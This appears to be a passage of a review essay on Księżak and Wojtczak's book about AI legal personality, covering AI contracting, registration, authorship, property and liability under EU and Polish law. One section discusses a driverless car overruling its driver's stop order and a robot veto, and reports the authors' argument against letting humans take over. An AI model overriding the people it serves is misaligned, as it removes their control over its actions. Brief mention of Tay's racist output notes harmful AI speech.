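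Księżak and Wojtczak compare this presumption to the reliability of the land register, but relying on a land register is most useful when the entry is wrong, because an honest buyer can be protected from the error. Under their proposal, a shop could check the AI register, find no problem, deliver the goods and still lose its contract because someone had hacked the customer's refrigerator. For the register to protect people who rely on it, as Księżak and Wojtczak also want, the contract would have to bind the owner, who could then sue the hacker or the manufacturer.

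### The refrigerator goes shopping

Once a system has capacity, the ordinary rules on agency apply. Under DCFR II.–6:105, an agent who acts in the principal's name and within the authority granted affects the principal's position as if the principal had acted. Someone who acts without authority does not bind the supposed principal and must compensate the other party (II.–6:107). The supposed principal can ratify the act, which then counts as authorised (II.–6:111).

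Księżak and Wojtczak apply these rules, together with their own rules on registration, to the refrigerator:

| What the refrigerator does | Does the contract bind the owner? | Who pays? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders food while the owner sleeps | Yes | The owner | II.–6:105 |
| Goes on ordering while the owner is in a coma | Yes, until a court or similar body ends the authorisation | The owner | II.–6:105 |
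| Buys a car, although its registered purpose is buying food | No, the contract is void | The provider, for any damage | Registration |
| Is told to buy "meat and dairy" and buys a dairy factory | Only if the owner ratifies | The owner after ratifying; otherwise the law must find someone to compensate the seller | II.–6:107 and 6:111 |
| Orders food without being on the register | No, though the law might make an exception if the owner knew and agreed | Whoever put it on the market or into service, for any damage | Registration |

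The case of the sleeping owner is easy, since human agents have always made contracts while their principals slept. The case of an owner in a coma is similar, because validity depends on the owner's state of mind when giving the authorisation. Księżak and Wojtczak expect the refrigerator to detect that the owner is unconscious from readings such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and to stop ordering. They would normally end its authority when the owner dies (p. 71). If a small child switches the machine on, there is no valid authorisation, and the contract could become valid only if a parent, or the child after growing up, confirmed it.

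The car and factory examples show how much depends on the wording of the register. A refrigerator registered only to buy food for a household lacks the capacity to buy either one, so both contracts would be void. Księżak and Wojtczak say elsewhere that a domestic refrigerator exceeds its registered purpose even by ordering two tons of butter (p. 100). Buying the factory becomes a question of authority only if the provider has registered the system for a broader purpose, such as representing people in contracts generally. If a general-purpose assistant had a narrow entry, many of the contracts its users want it to make would be void, while a broad entry would hardly limit it.

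If the owner refuses to ratify a refrigerator's purchase of a factory, II.–6:107 makes the refrigerator, as the unauthorised agent, liable to pay the seller damages. This exposes a gap in the case for agents that are not full persons. Księżak and Wojtczak's claim that the other party runs no risk because the principal is liable (p. 84) holds only while the agent stays within its authority. They suggest paying the seller from assets held by the AI, from insurance, or by making the provider, user or another person liable, preferably without the seller having to prove fault (pp. 86–87). They don't apply the exception in the same article, which denies damages to a seller who should have known that the agent lacked authority. That exception would probably cover someone who sells a factory to a refrigerator.

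An honest grocer who sells food to an unregistered refrigerator deserves more sympathy. Because the contract is void, the grocer, whose food is gone, has to sue for compensation instead of the price. The rule might also help a dishonest user, who could let an unregistered system buy goods for later delivery and disown the contracts if prices fell. Księżak and Wojtczak assume that anyone can easily check the register, which is fair to expect of a trading firm but less so of a market stallholder.

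Księżak and Wojtczak consider treating the unregistered system as its user's tool, which would bind the user to the contract. In chapter 4 they reject this because it would upset legal certainty (pp. 66–67), but in chapter 5 they allow it as one possibility where the user knew what the system was doing and consented (pp. 87–88). The second view is better for the grocer. The authorities could still fine the user or take the system off the market.

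### Intention, mistake and doubtful wording

A refrigerator that is authorised and registered must still intend the purchase. Under DCFR II.–4:102, a party's intention is inferred from its statements and conduct, as the other party reasonably understood them. Księżak and Wojtczak mention that dealers at old Polish horse markets closed a sale without a word, by spitting on their hands and shaking (p. 92). An order that reaches a shop in the usual form can show intention in the same way, whether a person or an AI system produced it.

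But this also supports the tool model, because if outward conduct is enough, an owner who connects a refrigerator to a shop and a bank account has arguably shown an intention to pay for what it orders. The agency model is more useful for questions of knowledge and mistake. Księżak and Wojtczak treat the data a system holds as what it "knows" and attribute that knowledge to its user, so the buyer of the stolen painting would have acted in bad faith (p. 200).

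Księżak and Wojtczak look for mistakes in the system too, rather than simply comparing its order with what the owner would have wanted. If the refrigerator buys wine for Friday and the owner goes out with friends, nobody has made a mistake. If the refrigerator had all the data it needed but processed them badly, they still find no mistake in law, but they do find one if a technical failure makes it send an order twice or ask for 100 kilograms of fruit instead of one (p. 101).

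Even then, the owner cannot always avoid the contract. DCFR II.–7:201 requires at least that the other party knew, or had reason to know, that the mistaken party would not otherwise have agreed to those terms. A greengrocer might well suspect this of a household that orders 100 kilograms of fruit, but has less reason to question two ordinary orders for milk. Księżak and Wojtczak say only that the general rules apply, and under those rules the owner would probably have to pay for the extra milk.

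Feeding a system false information, for example by describing a copper ring as gold, would count as fraud. So would failing to tell a human customer that the other side is using AI (p. 101).

Chapter 9 adds a rule for ambiguous contracts. Lawyers have long interpreted unclear terms against whoever drafted them. Księżak and Wojtczak extend this to AI systems as *in dubio contra AI*, "in case of doubt, against the AI". When a person negotiates with an AI system, courts should resolve doubts in the person's favour, even if both sides worked on the text and the person is a professional trader (p. 208). Their reasons are the machine's intellectual advantage and its duty to write clearly. The rule does not apply if the register settles what a word means. For a system that trades only in toys, "car" means a toy car (p. 206). Nor does it apply if the human side supplied a standard contract that the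 AI merely accepted.

The rule makes most sense when a large company's AI negotiates with a consumer. In the refrigerator example, the consumer uses the AI, and the other party may be a small vegetable shop. The shop would then benefit from the new rule and the consumer from existing consumer law. Księżak and Wojtczak notice the conflict and leave it to legislators (p. 210).

### The rules now in place

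The AI Act requires providers to enter certain high-risk AI systems in a public EU database, which exists for safety and not for contracts. The Act also defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends and describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 changes kept this definition. The Act does not make a system's power to conclude contracts depend on its intended purpose or its registration. A refrigerator that buys groceries is not on the list of high-risk uses, and an owner who uses AI for purely personal purposes has none of the duties the Act places on professional users.

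The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not bring the database closer to the universal register the book proposes, on which every AI contract would depend. The Commission had wanted to drop registration for systems that work in a high-risk area but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. The final law kept the duty but reduced the information providers must give. It also postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the most consequential change.

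In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a text that states can enact in full or adapt. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers AI, smart contracts and transactions between machines, and is meant to supplement existing laws on electronic transactions.

The UNCITRAL model law defines an automated system very differently from the book. Its definition includes any computer system that can act without human review or intervention, whether or not the system is deterministic. The model law therefore applies both to the vending machine and to the refrigerator that chooses which cheese to order, without anyone having to draw a line between automation and autonomy. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an action of the system to the person who uses the system to carry it out.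 It requires neither UCD nor registration.

This continues an older policy. Księżak and Wojtczak quote an explanatory note to the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracts, in which the UN commission's secretariat foresaw that machines might one day act "autonomously and not just automatically". The secretariat still warned against reading the convention as making a computer "the subject of rights and obligations" (p. 96). Księżak and Wojtczak find the convention's rule on input errors of little use for autonomous AI. Even so, states have not needed to give machines legal status to enforce the contracts that machines make.

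The European Law Institute, an association of scholars and practitioners that drafts model rules, has worked on rules for digital assistants that shop and make contracts for consumers. It too attributes the assistant's actions to the consumer, who becomes the party to the contract, so the assistant needs no legal personality.

Attribution alone does not determine who knew the painting was stolen. But a legislator could provide that the data in a system count as its user's knowledge, just as the DCFR already attributes a human helper's knowledge to a party. A court would then reach the same result as under the agency model while still treating the system as a tool.

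## What an AI system could own, create and answer for

In chapters 6 to 8, Księżak and Wojtczak ask whether an AI system should have a name, money or reputation of its own, even though an agent needs none of these to buy cheese for somebody else. They then turn to the harm an AI system might cause.

### A name and a reputation, but no right to exist

In continental law, "personal interests" are things like health, freedom, privacy and reputation. Each belongs to one person, who cannot sell it or give it up. The Polish Civil Code protects an open-ended list of them. Księżak and Wojtczak want a closed list for AI, so that a system would have only the interests legislators expressly granted, and only where these did not limit the fair rights of human beings (p. 114).

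Księżak and Wojtczak reject most of the candidate rights. They argue that an AI system has no right to exist, however good its novels or diagnoses, because authorised people must always be able to switch it off or destroy its code (p. 116). It also has no right to copy itself or keep its code intact. They deny it freedom "either now or in the future" (p. 121), and they deny it privacy because people want AI to be transparent. They deny it freedom of speech partly because companies could use that right to avoid responsibility. Microsoft apologised when its chatbot Tay made racist remarks, and Księżak and Wojtczak do not want a company in that position to plead its machine's freedom of speech instead (p. 123).

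An AI system's identity means more than its name or number in the register. People should attribute to a system the decisions it made, and not those it didn't make or that a hacker distorted (p. 127). Reputation matters too, because if a competitor falsely reports that a medical system misreads scans, doctors may stop using it and patients may suffer, even though the system feels nothing. The law protects the reputation of companies, which are not conscious either, on the same grounds (p. 128).

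In chapter 8, however, Księżak and Wojtczak write that AI does not have "its own" interests and that treating it as a subject serves only human ones (p. 156). The two chapters are compatible if a "personal interest" of AI is a protection for people that the law attaches to a machine. The system would not need the power to sue. The protection would mainly affect other people. For example, if the law names an AI as the author of a picture, the person who typed the request cannot claim authorship (p. 114).

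But on this reading the new concept adds little, because trade mark law and the rules on unfair competition already let a manufacturer stop a rival from using its product's name or lying about its quality. The term also makes it easy to equivocate in the way Księżak and Wojtczak warned against in their introduction, since the central cases of personal interests are rooted in human dignity.

### The machine as author

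Księżak and Wojtczak credit AI with authorship of only some works made with software. Someone who retouches a photograph with a computer is still its author. An installation by the artist Mario Klingemann generates an endless stream of portraits of nonexistent people, which Księżak and Wojtczak attribute fully to the AI. A program that composes in the style of a given composer lies in between, and its share of the authorship depends on its creative input (p. 132).

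Księżak and Wojtczak begin their argument for recognising AI as an author with the work rather than the person. Polish law defines a work as a manifestation of creative activity of an individual character, which they interpret as something new and unique. The definition does not mention intention or an emotional bond with the result, and AI clearly produces new and unique things that people value. They add that copyright has served many purposes. In England it began as a tool of censorship, when the Stationers' Company received a monopoly in 1557, and the law did not recognise authors as holders of the right until the Statute of Anne of 1710 (p. 135).

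This history shows that copyright can belong to somebody other than the author, but not that a non-human can be an author. The Polish definition also refers to creative *activity*, so a court could reasonably consider how a picture came about as well as the picture itself.

What they propose for the machine is modest. The AI would have the right of authorship, meaning the right to have its works attributed to it, and whoever owned the AI at the time would exercise that right. Other moral rights, such as protection of the work against distortion, would go directly to the author of the AI (p. 144). Legislators would decide who gets the money. Księżak and Wojtczak are worried about human artists, who cannot compete with programs that never stop producing, and they suggest three ways to share the profits (pp. 145–146):

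- a general tax on the use of AI or robots, which would include creative systems;
- a levy on creative AI or its works, with the proceeds going to existing human creators;
- a national or international foundation that would own the economic rights and subsidise new human work.

They concede that with any of these in place, whether AI can be an author becomes "almost indifferent from a legal point of view" (p. 147). Their remaining reasons for recognizing AI as an author are that the law should describe the facts accurately and that people would otherwise falsely claim machine-made works as their own. A duty to label such works, with a penalty for lying, would deal with false claims without creating a non-human author.

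US courts have since adopted the opposing view. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler, whose Creativity Machine appears in the book, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the machine as author and himself as owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges noted that copyright under the Act lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, passes to a spouse or children, and needs a signature to transfer. They added that joint authors must have intentions, whereas "machines lack minds and do not intend anything". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

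One passage of the judgment supports Księżak and Wojtczak's proposal that authorship and economic rights can be separated. The D.C. Circuit first reasoned that something unable to own property cannot be an author under the Act, because copyright vests in the author immediately. It then acknowledged that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law forbade them to own their copyrights. The court was interpreting a statute, which Congress could amend, and it did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author.

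European legislators are no more enthusiastic. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a resolution of 10 March 2026, members of the European Parliament share the book's concern that cheap generated content competes directly with human creators. But they reject copyright for content that AI generates entirely by itself, according to Jacobacci's *European Parliament Adopts Resolution on Copyright and Generative AI*. It is hard to say which policy is better for artists, because generated works that are free to copy can undercut human ones, but protecting them gives companies more reason to produce them.

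### Money for a purpose

Księżak and Wojtczak want some AI systems to own property mainly because a claim against a machine that owns nothing is worthless (p. 153). They are equally concerned that machines might grow rich at human expense, so they would limit ownership to what the system's registered purpose requires. A refrigerator's register entry might allow it to own "only money to a certain amount and only for buying food", and an autonomous car might own a fund that pays its insurance premiums (p. 155). Legislators could also stop AI from buying certain kinds of property, dealing with certain sellers, or bidding at bailiffs' auctions.

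This is much weaker than a company's ownership. A company can give money to charity, while an AI system would have access only to funds for its registered activities (pp. 156–157). Its property would also lack the constitutional protection that human property has. A prepaid account in the owner's name with a spending limit would have much the same effect for the refrigerator. The car's fund is more useful because it gives accident victims something to claim against, though compulsory insurance would do that too.

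The AI would remain somebody's property, and in principle the owner could destroy it. Księżak and Wojtczak make an exception where this would harm another person. For example, resetting a system that has long supported a suicidal patient might endanger the patient's life (p. 118). They compare a care robot whose lease has run out to a hospital ventilator, which most legal systems would not let its owner remove from a patient who needs it to breathe (p. 159). The right to keep the machine running belongs to the patient, so this part of the scheme does not require giving AI legal status.

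### When the machine overrules its owner

Suppose a driver tells a driverless car to stop immediately on a motorway. The car could obey, refuse, or stop at the next lay-by (p. 161). Księżak and Wojtczak point out that the last option, though it seems sensible, replaces the driver's judgement with the system's. They quote a 2016 study for the European Parliament in which Nathalie Nevejans proposed that robots should obey human orders but warn of danger, and should have an absolute veto where third parties are at risk. They find this proposal rational but note that it contradicts the idea that a human can always press "stop".

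Księżak and Wojtczak do not think traffic raises deep questions of human autonomy. Nobody feels degraded by being unable to choose a train's route, and rules about which side to drive on exist to coordinate people. Regulators will probably certify driverless cars only if they are at least as safe as human drivers, so Księżak and Wojtczak consider it unreasonable to let a less reliable human take over from a certified car (p. 167).

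Their hardest case is a driver who does take over and causes an accident that the AI would have avoided but no human could have. They say the standard of care for people should match human capabilities, while the standard for autonomous vehicles should depend on politics and on what is technically possible (p. 167). That seems to excuse the driver for reacting at human speed, but it leaves open whether taking over was itself careless, and they admit that their conclusions cannot be definite. They do expect that insurers will charge more for human driving and that legislators will eventually ban it (pp. 168–169).

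Certification shows how well a car performs over many journeys, but it is weaker evidence of how the car will perform at a particular moment. A driver who notices a flooded road that the sensors have missed has a good reason to take over, even from a car that is safer on average. Likewise, a doctor who notices something an AI has missed has a good reason to depart from its diagnosis. In 2019 Parliament asked for rules so that doctors would not follow an AI's diagnosis merely because they feared being sued. Księżak and Wojtczak reply by asking why patients should bear the risk of professional hubris (p. 168).

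This is in some tension with chapter 6, where they insist that humans must keep complete control over AI. They could answer that humanity keeps control by deciding what each system is for and whether it may operate, even though individual owners lose much of theirs. As they put it, visitors from outer space might look at our roads and conclude that the cars owned the people (p. 169).

### Abuse of right

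Ordinary owners also face limits. Article 5 of the Polish Civil Code bars people from using a right in a way that conflicts with its social and economic purpose or with "the principles of community coexistence". Księżak and Wojtczak distinguish this ban on abuse of rights, which depends on the right's purpose, from their limits on an AI's property, which depend on the AI's purpose (p. 156). A system could therefore stay within its registered purpose and still abuse a right.

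Chapter 10 deals with two situations where this might happen: a machine's intellectual advantage over a human being (10.4) and tacit collusion between systems (10.5). Greater intelligence or knowledge cannot be enough by itself, since antique dealers are allowed to know more than their customers. It looks more like abuse if a system works out that someone is lonely or in debt and uses this to obtain terms the person would otherwise refuse. But DCFR II.–7:207 already lets people avoid a contract if the other side knowingly exploited their distress or inexperience to take an excessive benefit. The broader doctrine would matter mainly after the contract is made, for example if a lender's system timed its demands for the moment when the borrower was least able to respond.

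Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. For example, the pricing systems of two petrol stations might each learn that the other matches any price cut within minutes, and both stop cutting prices. EU competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices, but parallel prices alone do not prove either. A motorist might argue that the stations used their freedom to set prices in a way that conflicts with the economic purpose of that freedom, which is competition. But each system did what a sensible human seller would have done with the same information, and a court would have to say what price it should have charged instead.

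### One accident under two schemes

Księżak and Wojtczak hold that damage caused by AI should be compensated "primarily on the principle of risk" (p. 170). Under this principle, also called strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that anybody was careless. They would also apply the rules on dangerous products, whether or not the AI has a body.

Suppose a care robot bought in 2027 rolls into the path of a visiting neighbour, who falls and breaks her hip. Her losses are €60,000. The robot has been learning from its owner's habits for months, and nobody can explain why it moved when it did.

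Under the book's scheme, the neighbour looks the robot up in the register and claims against it without proving fault. If it has a fund of €5,000 and insurance for up to €50,000, she is still €5,000 short unless the law also makes the owner or provider pay, which brings back the moral hazard problem from chapter 2. The owner is at fault only if he used the robot improperly or, for example, failed to make appropriate checks. Benefiting from the robot does not by itself make him culpable (p. 174).

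Strict liability still requires proof of causation. Here the neighbour can easily show that the robot knocked her over, even if its reasoning is opaque. Causation would be much harder to prove if she had followed a system's bad medical advice and then fallen ill, because she would have to show that the advice caused her illness. Księżak and Wojtczak quote the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, who thinks that neither explainability requirements nor strict liability is a good answer to the problem of opaque systems (pp. 125–126).

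In the rival scheme, the robot has no status and the neighbour sues its manufacturer. She must show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. If technical complexity makes proving this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows they are likely. She can then recover the full €60,000, and no fund limits what the manufacturer owes.

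She may still fail if the robot was as safe as anyone could expect and the fall was bad luck. She then needs a claim against the owner, but Księżak and Wojtczak note that householders are not generally liable without fault for accidents their belongings cause (p. 174). The book's scheme is better for her here because it provides strict liability backed by insurance, but legislators could impose both on the owner. Poland already makes the keeper of an ordinary car strictly liable in most road accidents, without giving the car any rights or duties.

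### What European law chose

The European Commission proposed two directives in September 2022, and only one survived. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main tools as lighter evidentiary requirements, court orders for evidence from AI providers, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. Parliament's internal market committee considered it "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

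The Product Liability Directive became law and supplies the rules for the claim against the robot's manufacturer. According to Inside Privacy, the main changes are that manufacturers are liable for defective AI and other software regardless of fault, and that people can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. EUbusiness adds that there must always be a business within the EU from which a victim can claim. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their own laws into line. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A recent correction moved that date by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

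Legislators agree with Księżak and Wojtczak that victims should often not have to prove fault and that it should not matter whether AI has a body. The legislators deal with opacity by changing the burden of proof, and they always make a person or company pay. This is good evidence that a liability scheme can cover AI without giving it legal status. The scheme has not yet begun to apply, so it is too early to say whether it will compensate victims well.

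The withdrawal of the other directive has less bearing on the book. Governments could not agree on how to help claimants prove human fault, and AI's own fault was never under discussion. National law therefore still governs most claims based on carelessness. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the official text of the new product rules, expressly allows national claims in contract, for fault, and under some forms of strict liability for operators.

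The book's idea that a machine can be at fault could also be most useful in national law. Księżak and Wojtczak write that when a household system wrongly imposes one resident's wishes on the others, "it is the AI, and not the user, that is at fault" (p. 173). In chapter 11 they consider whether culpability is a physical or a social fact (p. 282). If it is a social fact, like the legal statuses they discuss in chapter 2, a court could attribute it to something without a mind.

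Treating an AI system as capable of fault might fill a gap in the law. Under Article 430 of the Polish Civil Code, an employer is liable for damage that a subordinate causes through their own fault. If a hospital replaces a radiologist with an AI system that misses a tumour, there may be no subordinate at fault, and the patient could lose a claim against the hospital that would have succeeded before. The law could restore the claim by recognising the AI's fault. It could also do so by making the hospital liable whenever its system performs worse than a competent radiologist, although judges would still have to decide what to expect of a machine.

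The special sense of guilt that Księżak and Wojtczak defend in their closing chapter (p. 295) depends on the system's purpose. For the hospital's system, guilt could mean no more than reading scans worse than it should. The hospital would pay, and the system would need neither money nor rights of its own.
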